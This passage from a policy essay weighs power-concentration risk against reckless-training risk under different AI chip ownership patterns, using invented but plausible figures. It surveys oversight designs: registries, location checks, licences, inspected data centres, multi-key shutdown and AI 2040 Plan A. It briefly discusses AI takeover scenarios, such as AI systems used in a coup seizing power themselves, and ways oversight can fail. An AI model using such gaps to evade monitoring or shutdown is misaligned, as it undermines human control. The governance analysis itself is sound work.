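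Naam says he would change this preference if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Some well-informed people already believe this. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is nevertheless more afraid of people who use AI to oppress or kill others. Their disagreement is largely about probabilities, so a numerical comparison is useful.

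### Comparing the two risks

Let S be the probability that someone seizes power if one owner dominates the world's compute, and R the probability that a reckless training run causes a catastrophe if 1,000 owners share that compute. Suppose for now that both outcomes are equally bad. The next table gives invented but plausible figures for how much of each risk is present under three patterns of ownership.

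| Ownership | Share of S | Share of R |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant owner | 100% | 20% |
| 20 similar owners | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 similar owners | 30% | 100% |

The first division reduces the risk of a seizure most, because each of 20 large owners has rivals of similar strength. Dividing the compute further helps less, since small owners are easier to buy or coerce. The risk of a reckless run keeps growing as more owners decide for themselves, as calculated earlier. Adding the two risks, which slightly overstates the total because both could happen, gives these results:

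| Probabilities | One owner | 20 owners | 1,000 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 2%, R = 10% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 10.6% |
| S = 10%, R = 10% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 13.0% |
| S = 20%, R = 2% | 20.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

A different pattern is safest in each row. With these guesses, 20 owners are safer than one if S is more than a third of R, and 1,000 are safer than 20 only if S is more than six times R. Moderate dispersal therefore suits many people who disagree about which danger is greater.

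That result depends on the owners checking one another. Suppose they were so easy to buy or coerce that 90% of the seizure risk remained with either 20 or 1,000 owners. Someone who put both probabilities at 10% would then prefer a single owner, because the overall risk would be 12%, compared with 13% for 20 owners. Going from 20 owners to 1,000 would never be worthwhile, because it would add reckless runs without making a seizure less likely.

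The choice between the three patterns depends only on the ratio of S to R. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a potential superintelligence and compare it to electricity and the internet. Someone who agreed with them might reduce both probabilities a hundredfold. The preferred pattern would stay the same, but the differences between the patterns would be so small that ordinary concerns, such as the cost of running many small data centres, could decide the choice.

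Published estimates don't fit the formula exactly. Hubinger's figure covers extinction from AI in general, whoever owns the chips. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the alignment researcher says that on the current path there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is an estimate of what AI could do, and such a system might act for its owner or for itself, so the figure is a reason to raise both S and R.

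The harms may also be unequal, and the two risks are connected. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to carry it out, with few people able to keep those systems under control. The systems could then easily take power for themselves. Suppose a dictatorship is half as bad as a permanent AI takeover, and 40% of seizures end in such a takeover. The average harm of a seizure is then

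0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

of the harm of a takeover. Someone who had counted seizures at only half weight would have to raise that to 0.7, which favours more dispersal.

Better oversight has a similar effect. If an overseer could halve the risk of a reckless run among 1,000 owners, with everything else in the first table unchanged, 1,000 owners would be safer than 20 whenever S was greater than R, instead of only when S was six times R. This assumes that the overseer's own powers don't make a seizure easier.

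## Ways to see large runs without concentrating ownership

Wide dispersal would be much easier to defend if an overseer could halve the risk of reckless training among many small owners. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several designs that might help, although most were meant to address smuggling or support a treaty between the United States and China. To work with scattered owners, a design has to reveal training runs that pool many owners' chips, leave ownership divided, cover chips already sold, and keep users' work private.

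### A registry of chips and their owners

In a chip registry, every advanced chip gets an identification number at the factory, and its owner reports each sale and move until the chip is scrapped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of radioactive material. If ownership is dispersed, the registry would have to name the actual owners of each holding, not just shell companies, and show which holdings are linked.

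New chips are fairly easy to register. All advanced AI chips have features smaller than 14 nanometres, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips. A registrar could therefore get nearly complete lists from a handful of firms. The same paper concludes that a registry needs some engineering but no new science.

Chips that have already left the factory are harder to register, and some have changed owners several times. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who says the American export-control agency has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. In one case, smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A registrar would have to combine sales records with declarations from owners. Honest owners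 would have a reason to declare their chips if nobody could legally resell, repair or rent out an unregistered one.

The number of owners affects the registrar's work in two ways. Suppose the million chips from the earlier example are divided equally among their owners, and an official works 1,600 hours a year. Suppose also that checking an owner's identity takes two hours a year, and that a yearly visit to confirm the chips are there takes two inspectors two days (32 hours total).

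| Equal owners | Chips each | Staff for identity checks | Staff for yearly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 or 2 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,250 | 20,000 |

Inspecting 50,000 chips would take longer than two days, but even if each visit took 20 days, four inspectors could cover all 20 owners. The paperwork is manageable in every row. Governments already register tens of millions of cars, and an H100 costs about as much as a car. The visits become unworkable somewhere between 1,000 owners and a million. Visiting 50,000 owners would require 1,000 inspectors, and with a million owners the state would have to inspect a million homes every year.

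Random visits would need far fewer people. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days takes about 32,000 of the million chips, or 3.2%. If an overseer visited 100 households at random during the run, the chance of reaching at least one participant would be

1 − 0.968^100 ≈ 96%.

After two years of sixfold yearly gains in training efficiency, about 890 chips could do the same job, and a 95% chance of finding one of them would take about 3,400 visits. So it is surprisingly easy to find a very large pool of small owners by sampling, but not a small pool. The inspector would also have to be able to tell what the chip was computing, which a registry doesn't record. By itself, a registry shows only who could take part in a pooled run.

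### Where to draw the line for small owners

Exempting holdings below a minimum size is the obvious way to spare households. The strictest threshold in the literature comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. That goes well beyond registration, since the owner of three ordinary servers would have to move them to a facility with inspectors.

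The next table compares this threshold with two higher ones that would exempt more small owners. The last column shows how long it would take, assuming sixfold yearly gains, before an owner at each threshold could match today's 10^26 FLOP model in 90 days on its own.

| Largest exempt holding (H100-equivalents) | Approximate price | FLOP in 90 days | Such owners needed for 10^26 | Time until one is enough |
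|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 5 × 10^22 | about 2,000 | 4 years 3 months |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 320 | 3 years 3 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3.1 × 10^24 | 33 | 1 year 11 months |

A line of 1,000 would exempt most universities and small companies but would be out of date in less than two years. A line of 16 would last longest but would catch many more harmless people. All three lines exempt the million households with a single chip, so a registry with a minimum holding would leave out their million chips. It would also give owners just above the line a reason to split their holdings.

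Every participant in Covenant-72B, one of the pooled runs described earlier, would have exceeded the lowest threshold, because joining required at least eight B200 chips, which are faster than 16 H100s. Most contributors to Pluralis-8B, another of those runs, would have fallen below it, although the run as a whole was large enough to need approval.

One compromise is to set different thresholds for different duties. Registering a name and a number of chips takes an owner very little effort, so that duty could start at 16 chips. Moving machines into a monitored building is a serious burden, so that duty could start much higher, at least for now. Scher and colleagues would probably object that a higher threshold leaves too much compute unwatched. They would be right about a treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, but an overseer that only wants warning of large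 runs can accept more risk.

### Whether oversight can stop at AI chips

A registry of AI chips works only if the overseer can distinguish them from other computer hardware. If Milton Mueller is right that governing compute would require control of all the world's computers, the registry would have to include every laptop.

The usual reply is that large training runs use chips unlike those in most computers. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because these chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. They put the price of one H100 at about $31,000. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominate the manufacturing of advanced logic chips. Lawmakers can also write the distinction between specialised chips and consumer hardware into law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act,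 an American bill on tracking exported chips, explicitly excludes consumer hardware and edge devices such as phones.

This answers Mueller for the largest runs. It is less convincing for pooled runs, because Pluralis-8B showed that gaming cards can be used for them. A run of 10^25 FLOP would now take about 57,000 contributors like those in that project, but after two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, about 1,600 could train an equally good model. The boundary between AI chips and other computers will therefore matter less as training needs less computing power, and the concentration of chipmaking could weaken too. Even then, the overseer could look for the projects that recruit owners of gaming computers, without having to control every such computer.

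### Chips that prove where they are

A registry depends on owners telling the truth about where their chips are. Location checks test this by timing a signal. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds came from a distance of at most

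d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

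IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds delay-based schemes the most promising way to verify a chip's location. One estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the cost of several dozen landmarks at less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has the secure hardware needed to reply to a landmark, so software could add many chips already in use to the scheme. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

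The checks are only as reliable as the secret key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract it. They propose identifying chips by differences in their hardware, and in small tests they correctly recognised up to 100% of chips.

Checking chips' locations could work very well for export control, but it adds little to the oversight of pooled runs. If 33,000 households train a model together, every chip is where its owner said it was. An accuracy of hundreds of kilometres is also too coarse to show that several owners have put their machines in the same building. The main benefit for an overseer would be catching registered chips that have left the country.

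The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose signal checks or settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

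The chip industry has questioned whether signal checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

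A spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive has given the chip bills new momentum. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in mid-November that Republicans wanted to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips on 3 December, and the head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. The same day, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). If the Chip Security Act is one of the three, it could become law within weeks, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for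 more than half a century.

Even so, the location checks would apply only to exported chips. About three-quarters of the compute in AI supercomputers is in the United States, and an American pool could use it without any such checks.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

A licensed chip carries a permit that expires. In one design, small circuits on the chip count down an allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new permit signed with an authority's key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which a chip with an expired permit runs at 1% of its normal speed, so a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years.

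Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up to 4 × 10^8, about 0.5% of the 8 × 10^10 transistors on an H100. Intel has set a commercial precedent by selling processors with features that customers unlock by paying.

Licences alone wouldn't reveal a pooled run. Renewals would show which chips were still in service, and a counter on each chip could show how much arithmetic it had done, but 32,000 separate counters wouldn't show that their chips had worked on the same model. To learn that, the authority would have to renew a licence only if the owner declared what the chip was for. That would give whoever controlled renewals enormous power over everyone with a chip. Ownership could be widely divided on paper while one office decided which owners could use their chips.

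The bigger practical problem is time. Chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop the first secure versions, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. Older chips would have no such circuits. If the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year from 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, nearly 200 million would lack the feature after 18 months, enough for about 6,000 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Many would wear out over the following years, but training is likely to get much cheaper in that time.

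Foster wanted something like this at first. In 2025 he told Reuters that his planned bill would prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence under the export rules. But according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the Act states that it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

A related proposal would limit how fast chips can exchange data outside an approved group, for example to 1 gigabyte a second. This would do little about pooled runs, because methods already exist for training over home connections, which are more than 130 times slower than that limit.

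### Many owners in one inspected building

The work of inspecting chips depends more on how many buildings hold them than on how many people or companies own them. Suppose the million chips stood in 20 colocation centres, with 50,000 in each. Inspectors would have 20 addresses to visit whether 20 companies owned the chips or a million households owned one each. Ten inspectors in each building would make 200 in total, compared with 20,000 for the same chips in people's homes. At $150,000 a year each, the 200 inspectors would cost $30 million a year, or $30 per chip, which is about 0.1% of a chip's price.

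An owner would keep legal title to particular machines, choose what to run on them, and have the right to sell them or move them to another approved building. The operator would record who used how much computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates site inspections as ready for use because they need no new technology. Inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring, although a permanent team in each building would reduce the gaps. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to have continuing physical access at first.

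This is the best hardware design for revealing a pooled run. The operator can see when machines with different owners start exchanging large amounts of data, without reading it. Covenant-72B's participants, for instance, worked separately for long stretches and exchanged results in short, regular bursts, an unusual pattern for unrelated customers. A pool spread across several buildings would be harder to recognise, and the operators would have to compare records.

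Shared premises can also house chips that people already own, if the owners agree to move them or the law requires it. Forcing every household to move its chips would be excessive and would defeat part of the purpose of dispersal, because people who want a chip as protection against a hostile government or company want it within reach. A chip in a distant building is useless to them if someone cuts its connection. Shared premises are also easier to seize, so they should be spread across several countries, and no company should operate more than one or two of them.

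A sensible minimum might therefore be a holding large enough to train something dangerous, either alone or combined with a few others. Owners with less than that could keep their machines at home, while those with more would have a choice of several competing buildings to house them.

### Checking what kind of work the chips do

An overseer would learn more from any of these arrangements if it could also check what the chips were computing. Power use is the crudest indicator. Training draws a lot of electricity for a long time, but so do weather models and molecular simulations, and nobody has published figures for how often an overseer relying on power use alone would confuse them with training.

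More exact methods check the training computation itself. A developer can save copies of the model at intervals during training, and an inspector can then repeat a sample of the steps on a trusted cluster to see whether they produce the next copy. Secure hardware in the chips could one day confirm this without revealing the data, but as of April 2026 it didn't support workloads spread over many chips, so it couldn't be used for any large run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes layers of such methods on the chip, around the chip and among the staff, including taps on network cables and sensors that measure compute. The field is still young, and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of a workshop in Berkeley, reports as a problem that researchers in the field had rarely met to agree on who should do what.

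Repeating a sample of the work confirms that a declared run was what its developer said it was, but finding an undeclared run requires someone to account for all the chips. Two proposals in November 2026 aimed to do this.

Lifland wants the leading AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that there are no other chips. Ruling out other chips is the harder task, and it becomes more difficult when chips have many owners.

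Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the reports could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, the person or program that started it, and the code or model involved.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI, into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
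3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor checks the report against the logs.

In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that improves capabilities and 19% on serving customers. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company would have strong reasons to misreport. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's chips, it is still a lot. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 90 days.

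The proposal suits large companies that already keep detailed logs. As with customer checks, a fixed cost is hardest on small owners. A $200,000 audit would take about 11% of what 100 chips earn in a year. Among medium-sized owners, though, the logs could reveal a pooled run quite well, because every contributor would have to record that its chips were working on someone else's model, and an auditor could compare those entries with the coordinator's. Compute outside the company's own logs is among the loopholes that Dean and Larsen worry about most.

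Privacy depends on who sees the logs. The public would see percentages and a few project descriptions, while the auditor would see far more, including records of customers' conversations unless a customer's contract forbids the company to keep them.

A different approach is to prevent training at some sites, so that nobody has to check for it there. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes measures that would let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. One is to wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, before anyone can copy out an updated model. Another is to recompute a site's outputs to check that it sends out only the answers it is supposed to produce. By the article's estimate, either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and governments might need about a year to put them in place.

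This would suit dispersed ownership unusually well. An owner of 1,000 chips could still run dozens of copies of a strong model for self-defence or business, but could no longer join a pool or train a model alone. The drawback is that small owners could not develop their own models and would depend on whoever published the ones they ran. People who support dispersal because they want more independent developers would gain very little.

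### Rewards for insiders who report

People can reveal what the hardware doesn't. A pooled run has many participants, and any of them might tell the authorities. Suppose each person who understands the project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 20 such people in one company, the chance that at least one reports is 18%. If 33 companies took part and ten people in each knew about it, the chance would be

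1 − 0.99^330 ≈ 96%.

The real figure would be lower because colleagues tend to share loyalties and fears. Still, this kind of oversight gets stronger as more owners take part, provided they know what they have joined.

A reward could make each person more likely to speak up. A useful model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. For compute, a share of the fine would work against a consortium of companies, but the government would have to offer a fixed sum for reports on a loose network that has no money to pay a fine. Rewards also attract false reports, which somebody has to investigate.

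Current American bills focus on protecting informants rather than paying them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if their company has broken no law. California's SB 53 protects such warnings only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill, this time covering contractors too.

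These protections matter to an engineer who might lose a job, but not to a volunteer in an open network. A reward would be a better incentive for the volunteer, but Grassley's bill doesn't include one.

Insiders can report on old chips as easily as new ones, and rewarding them for it requires no change in ownership. Rewards also threaten privacy less than permanent monitoring does, because authorities receive information only when someone chooses to report it. But an overseer can't rely on anyone coming forward, so rewards work best as a check on the other designs, for instance by prompting insiders to report chips that an owner left out of the registry.

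### The designs side by side

| Design | Does it reveal a pooled run? | Does it leave ownership divided? | Does it cover chips already sold? | Does it keep users' work private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | No, only who could take part | Yes | Partly, if owners declare them | Yes, but it lists who owns what |
| Location checks | No | Yes | Partly, on chips such as the H100 | Yes |
| Renewable licences | Only if owners must declare each use | On paper, but the licensing authority could stop any chip | No | Yes, unless owners must declare each use |
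| Shared, inspected buildings | Yes within a building, less reliably across several | Yes, but the machines are easier to seize | Yes, if owners move them | Mostly, since inspectors need only traffic and power records |
| Compute disclosures | Yes, if every contributor keeps honest logs | Yes, but small owners may not be able to afford the audit | Yes | From the public, but not from the auditor |
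| Sites that can't train | It prevents one instead | Yes, but owners can't develop models | Probably, since the limits apply to the site | Partly, because someone has to recompute the outputs |
| Rewards for insiders | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

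## Who would hold the power to inspect and switch off compute

By the earlier estimates, an overseer that halved the risk of reckless training would make wide dispersal much safer, as long as its powers didn't make a seizure of power easier. That condition is hard to meet, because an overseer that can inspect and switch off everyone's chips has the power that supporters of dispersed ownership want no one to have. A president who controlled it could shut down every opponent's machines and leave the government's running. The thousand owners would still have legal title to their chips, but they couldn't use them. An overseer that couldn't switch off chips might see a dangerous training run and be unable to stop it.

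If the basic risks of a seizure and of a reckless run are both 10%, as in the earlier figures, the combined risk with 1,000 owners and no overseer is 13%. An overseer that halves the risk of reckless runs and has no other effect reduces the total to 8%. But if the overseer can disable any chip it chooses, whoever controls it is in effect a dominant owner. The full 10% risk of a seizure then returns, and the total is 15%, which is worse than having no overseer.

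There are other options, because the dilemma assumes that one body holds all the powers of oversight, can use them against any chip it picks and keeps them indefinitely. A designer can change each of these conditions. Even without a switch built into the chips, a court can order a data centre's operator to stop a run, and an electricity company can cut off a site that draws tens of megawatts. A built-in switch matters mainly when the machines are too scattered to reach in this way, or when a run would finish before a court could act.

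### Seeing, judging and stopping

Oversight involves three powers that different bodies can hold. They are the power to find out who owns which chips and what large jobs those chips are running, the power to decide whether a run breaks the rules, and the power to stop the chips. Many countries divide wiretapping in a similar way. The police gather the grounds for suspicion, a judge grants the warrant, and the telephone company connects the tap.

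Suppose an inspectorate, a panel of judges and an enforcement agency each hold one power. Each has an independent 10% chance of capture, meaning that someone has bribed, threatened or replaced its leaders. To switch off a rival's chips through official channels, a would-be ruler needs all three bodies, and the chance of that is 0.1^3, or 0.1%. But to protect a dangerous run, the same person needs only one. The inspectorate could ignore the run, the panel could approve it, or the agency could fail to act. The chance that at least one of them is under someone's control is

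1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%.

Dividing oversight by function therefore protects well against abuse but makes it easier to block necessary action.

If three inspectorates watch the same chips and any one of them can report a run to the panel, a would-be ruler has to capture all three to hide it. This lowers the chance of a protected run from 27% to about 19%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the panel and the agency. It also reduces privacy, because three bodies now hold the same records. Even a body that can only inspect is a danger to people the government dislikes, because it knows who has the means to resist.

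Better measuring equipment could reduce how much inspectors need to know. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would place narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres. Rival governments would also set up a data centre that both had checked, which could run computations without exposing private data. Inspectors might then learn that a training run had exceeded a limit without reading anyone's work. The scheme does not require an off switch, so governments could adopt it without deciding who should be able to stop a run.

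Equipment is less able to improve judging. Somebody has to decide whether 32,000 chips are missing from the accounts because of a clerical error or a secret project, and whether a developer's safety argument is sound. They may have little time, because runs will get shorter as training gets cheaper. As a compromise, a single judge could order a pause of a few days, which would lapse unless a larger panel confirmed it. If the judge couldn't renew the order, someone who gained control of the judge could interrupt training only briefly.

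### Approval by several keyholders

The power to stop can itself have several holders. Each holds a secret digital key, and the chips obey a shutdown order only if enough of the holders have signed it. Suppose there are five holders and any three can order a shutdown. If each has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least three are under outside control is

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.9%.

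With a single keyholder it would be 10%. Requiring three of five holders to agree also makes necessary action more reliable. If each holder wrongly refuses 20% of the time, the group fails to act only when at least three refuse, which happens 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single holder. The next table gives the results for other rules.

| Signatures needed out of five | Chance that captured holders could order a shutdown | Chance that a needed shutdown fails |
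|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring two or three signatures is better than giving one holder sole power, because it makes both wrongful shutdowns and missed ones less likely. The choice between two and three depends on which of those errors would do more harm.

All these figures depend on the holders being independent. If all five were in the same country, one coup could capture them all. Suppose such a coup has a 5% chance of happening, and separate attempts bring each holder's total risk of capture to the same 10% as before. The chance that someone controls at least three then rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Adding more holders in that country could never bring it below 5%.

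Correlated capture also makes necessary action less reliable, because captured holders would refuse to stop their captor's own run. If the holders otherwise refuse independently 20% of the time, a needed shutdown of that run fails in

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.058 ≈ 10.5%

of cases, compared with 5.8% before. If the holders always acted as one, the figures would be the same as for a single holder, 10% and 20%.

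The choice of holders therefore matters at least as much as their number. Holders from rival countries are unlikely to fall to the same coup, but they may have political reasons to refuse. If rivalry raised each holder's chance of wrongly refusing from 20% to 40%, the rule of three would fail 32% of the time, more often than a single holder with a 20% chance of wrongly refusing.

### Buterin's weekly signatures

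Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, suggested in *d/acc* (January 2025) adding a secure component to industrial AI hardware that would let it run only if three major international bodies all signed an approval every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The approval would be the same for every device, so the bodies couldn't keep one machine running without allowing all the others to run.

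This stops the licensing office from choosing whose chips work, which is the worst feature of ordinary renewable licences. It also favours stopping over continuing, because any one of the three can cause a pause by refusing to sign. If each has a 10% chance of capture, there is a 27% chance that a captor could halt the world's industrial AI chips. But if each wrongly keeps signing 20% of the time, a needed pause fails only 0.8% of the time, because all three must make that mistake. A captor would have less reason to abuse this switch than an ordinary one, since it would also stop the captor's own chips. The exception is a captor who depends less on AI than everyone else or has a large stock of chips without the component.

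Buterin would prefer to rely on legal liability, including for owners whose equipment an AI system takes over while causing a catastrophe. That would give even small owners a reason to secure their machines, without anyone inspecting them. The weekly signatures are a fallback in case liability isn't enough, meant to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of connecting every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to it. He also thinks it would be harder to exempt armies from a technical rule that treats all devices alike than from a legal order to shut down.

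The scheme can't stop one dangerous run without stopping nearly everything else. With 50 million H100-equivalents worldwide renting at $2 an hour, a complete halt would idle about $17 billion of chip time a week, so the three bodies would probably hesitate to impose one on ambiguous evidence. A cut of 90–99% would still leave between 500,000 and 5 million H100-equivalents working, enough for about 15 to 150 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. Such a cut would slow the leading laboratories considerably but wouldn't prevent smaller groups from reaching the legal thresholds.

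Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer now will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. Similarly, at the sixfold rate, a job that needs 32,000 chips now would need about four chips in five years.

### Rival states as inspectors

The fullest design for sharing these powers is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that the United States and China don't trust each other, and so gives each the means to watch the other. Astral Codex Ten describes the main steps:

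1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories.
2. They trace nearly all existing chips.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites. Auditors from the other country check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Developing this equipment would take a year or two.
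4. They agree on a limit to how capable AI may become, and raise it in both countries at the same time.

Under Plan A, existing companies would go on training and selling models inside the licensed sites. According to Rodriguez and Cox, there would be no global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. Rival countries would therefore share the power to monitor, but each government would make most decisions about violations and shutdowns in its own country. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

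It does less to spread ownership of chips. Many companies in many countries could have advanced AI, but a household or university that owned a cluster would have to move it to a licensed site. In the scenario, Americans receive a yearly dividend tied to compute, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033. The dividend would give them an income from AI, but they would have no chips to withhold from a government they distrusted.

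The deal is also temporary. Astral Codex Ten points out that arms control agreements tend to collapse, as New START did in 2026. If university-scale hardware becomes enough to train dangerous AI, no such deal could work, because anyone might have a few scattered supercomputers. The plan therefore pauses AI development in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and uses those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. If that succeeds, governments would give trustworthy AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons around 2040, while people continued to decide ordinary policy. Anyone who opposes unaccountable power would want very strong evidence before accepting that step.

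### Objections about judgement and enforcement

A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), argues that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but barely explains how they would decide what to allow. In the plan's own scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators consider the method safe and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a mutual ban. The essay objects that a treaty is supposed to narrow such bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure does. Any procedure that suited one government would probably be unacceptable to the other.

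Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks transparency and a mutual threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each case as it arose. That may be true, but two keyholders can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. If each wrongly refuses 20% of the time and both must agree to a ban, a needed ban fails in 36% of cases. If either can impose a ban alone, the failure rate falls to 4%, but each government can then veto the other's research. A third party with a deciding vote would solve this only if both governments trusted it.

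Under Plan A, each country could destroy the other's compute but would lose its own in return, which the essay calls mutually assured compute destruction. The critic thinks this is less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a majority opinion among experts who often disagree. A country that depended less on AI chips might also destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Governments would need milder measures to try first, such as suspending work at one site.

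Other arrangements would replace this difficulty with different ones. *5 Plan A Scenarios* considers putting development in one shared location. This would make monitoring easy, but participants would have to settle disputes among themselves, and physical control of the site would be extremely valuable. The article also considers full deterrence, in which each side may take strong action when the other seems to be moving towards superintelligence. This needs no common overseer, but each government would judge its rival on its own.

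A commenter on the critical essay raised a deeper objection to any such division of power. The commenter argued that for every plan that avoids concentrating power, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the people running it keep the power for themselves, and they would always have a reason to choose that one. The keyholders could collude to take the power, and the calculation that assumes each is captured independently would then be far too optimistic. Kokotajlo replied that concentration is a matter of degree, and that a consortium including several democracies is much less bad than one global dictator. Collusion is also harder to sustain if the public can see what the overseers are doing.

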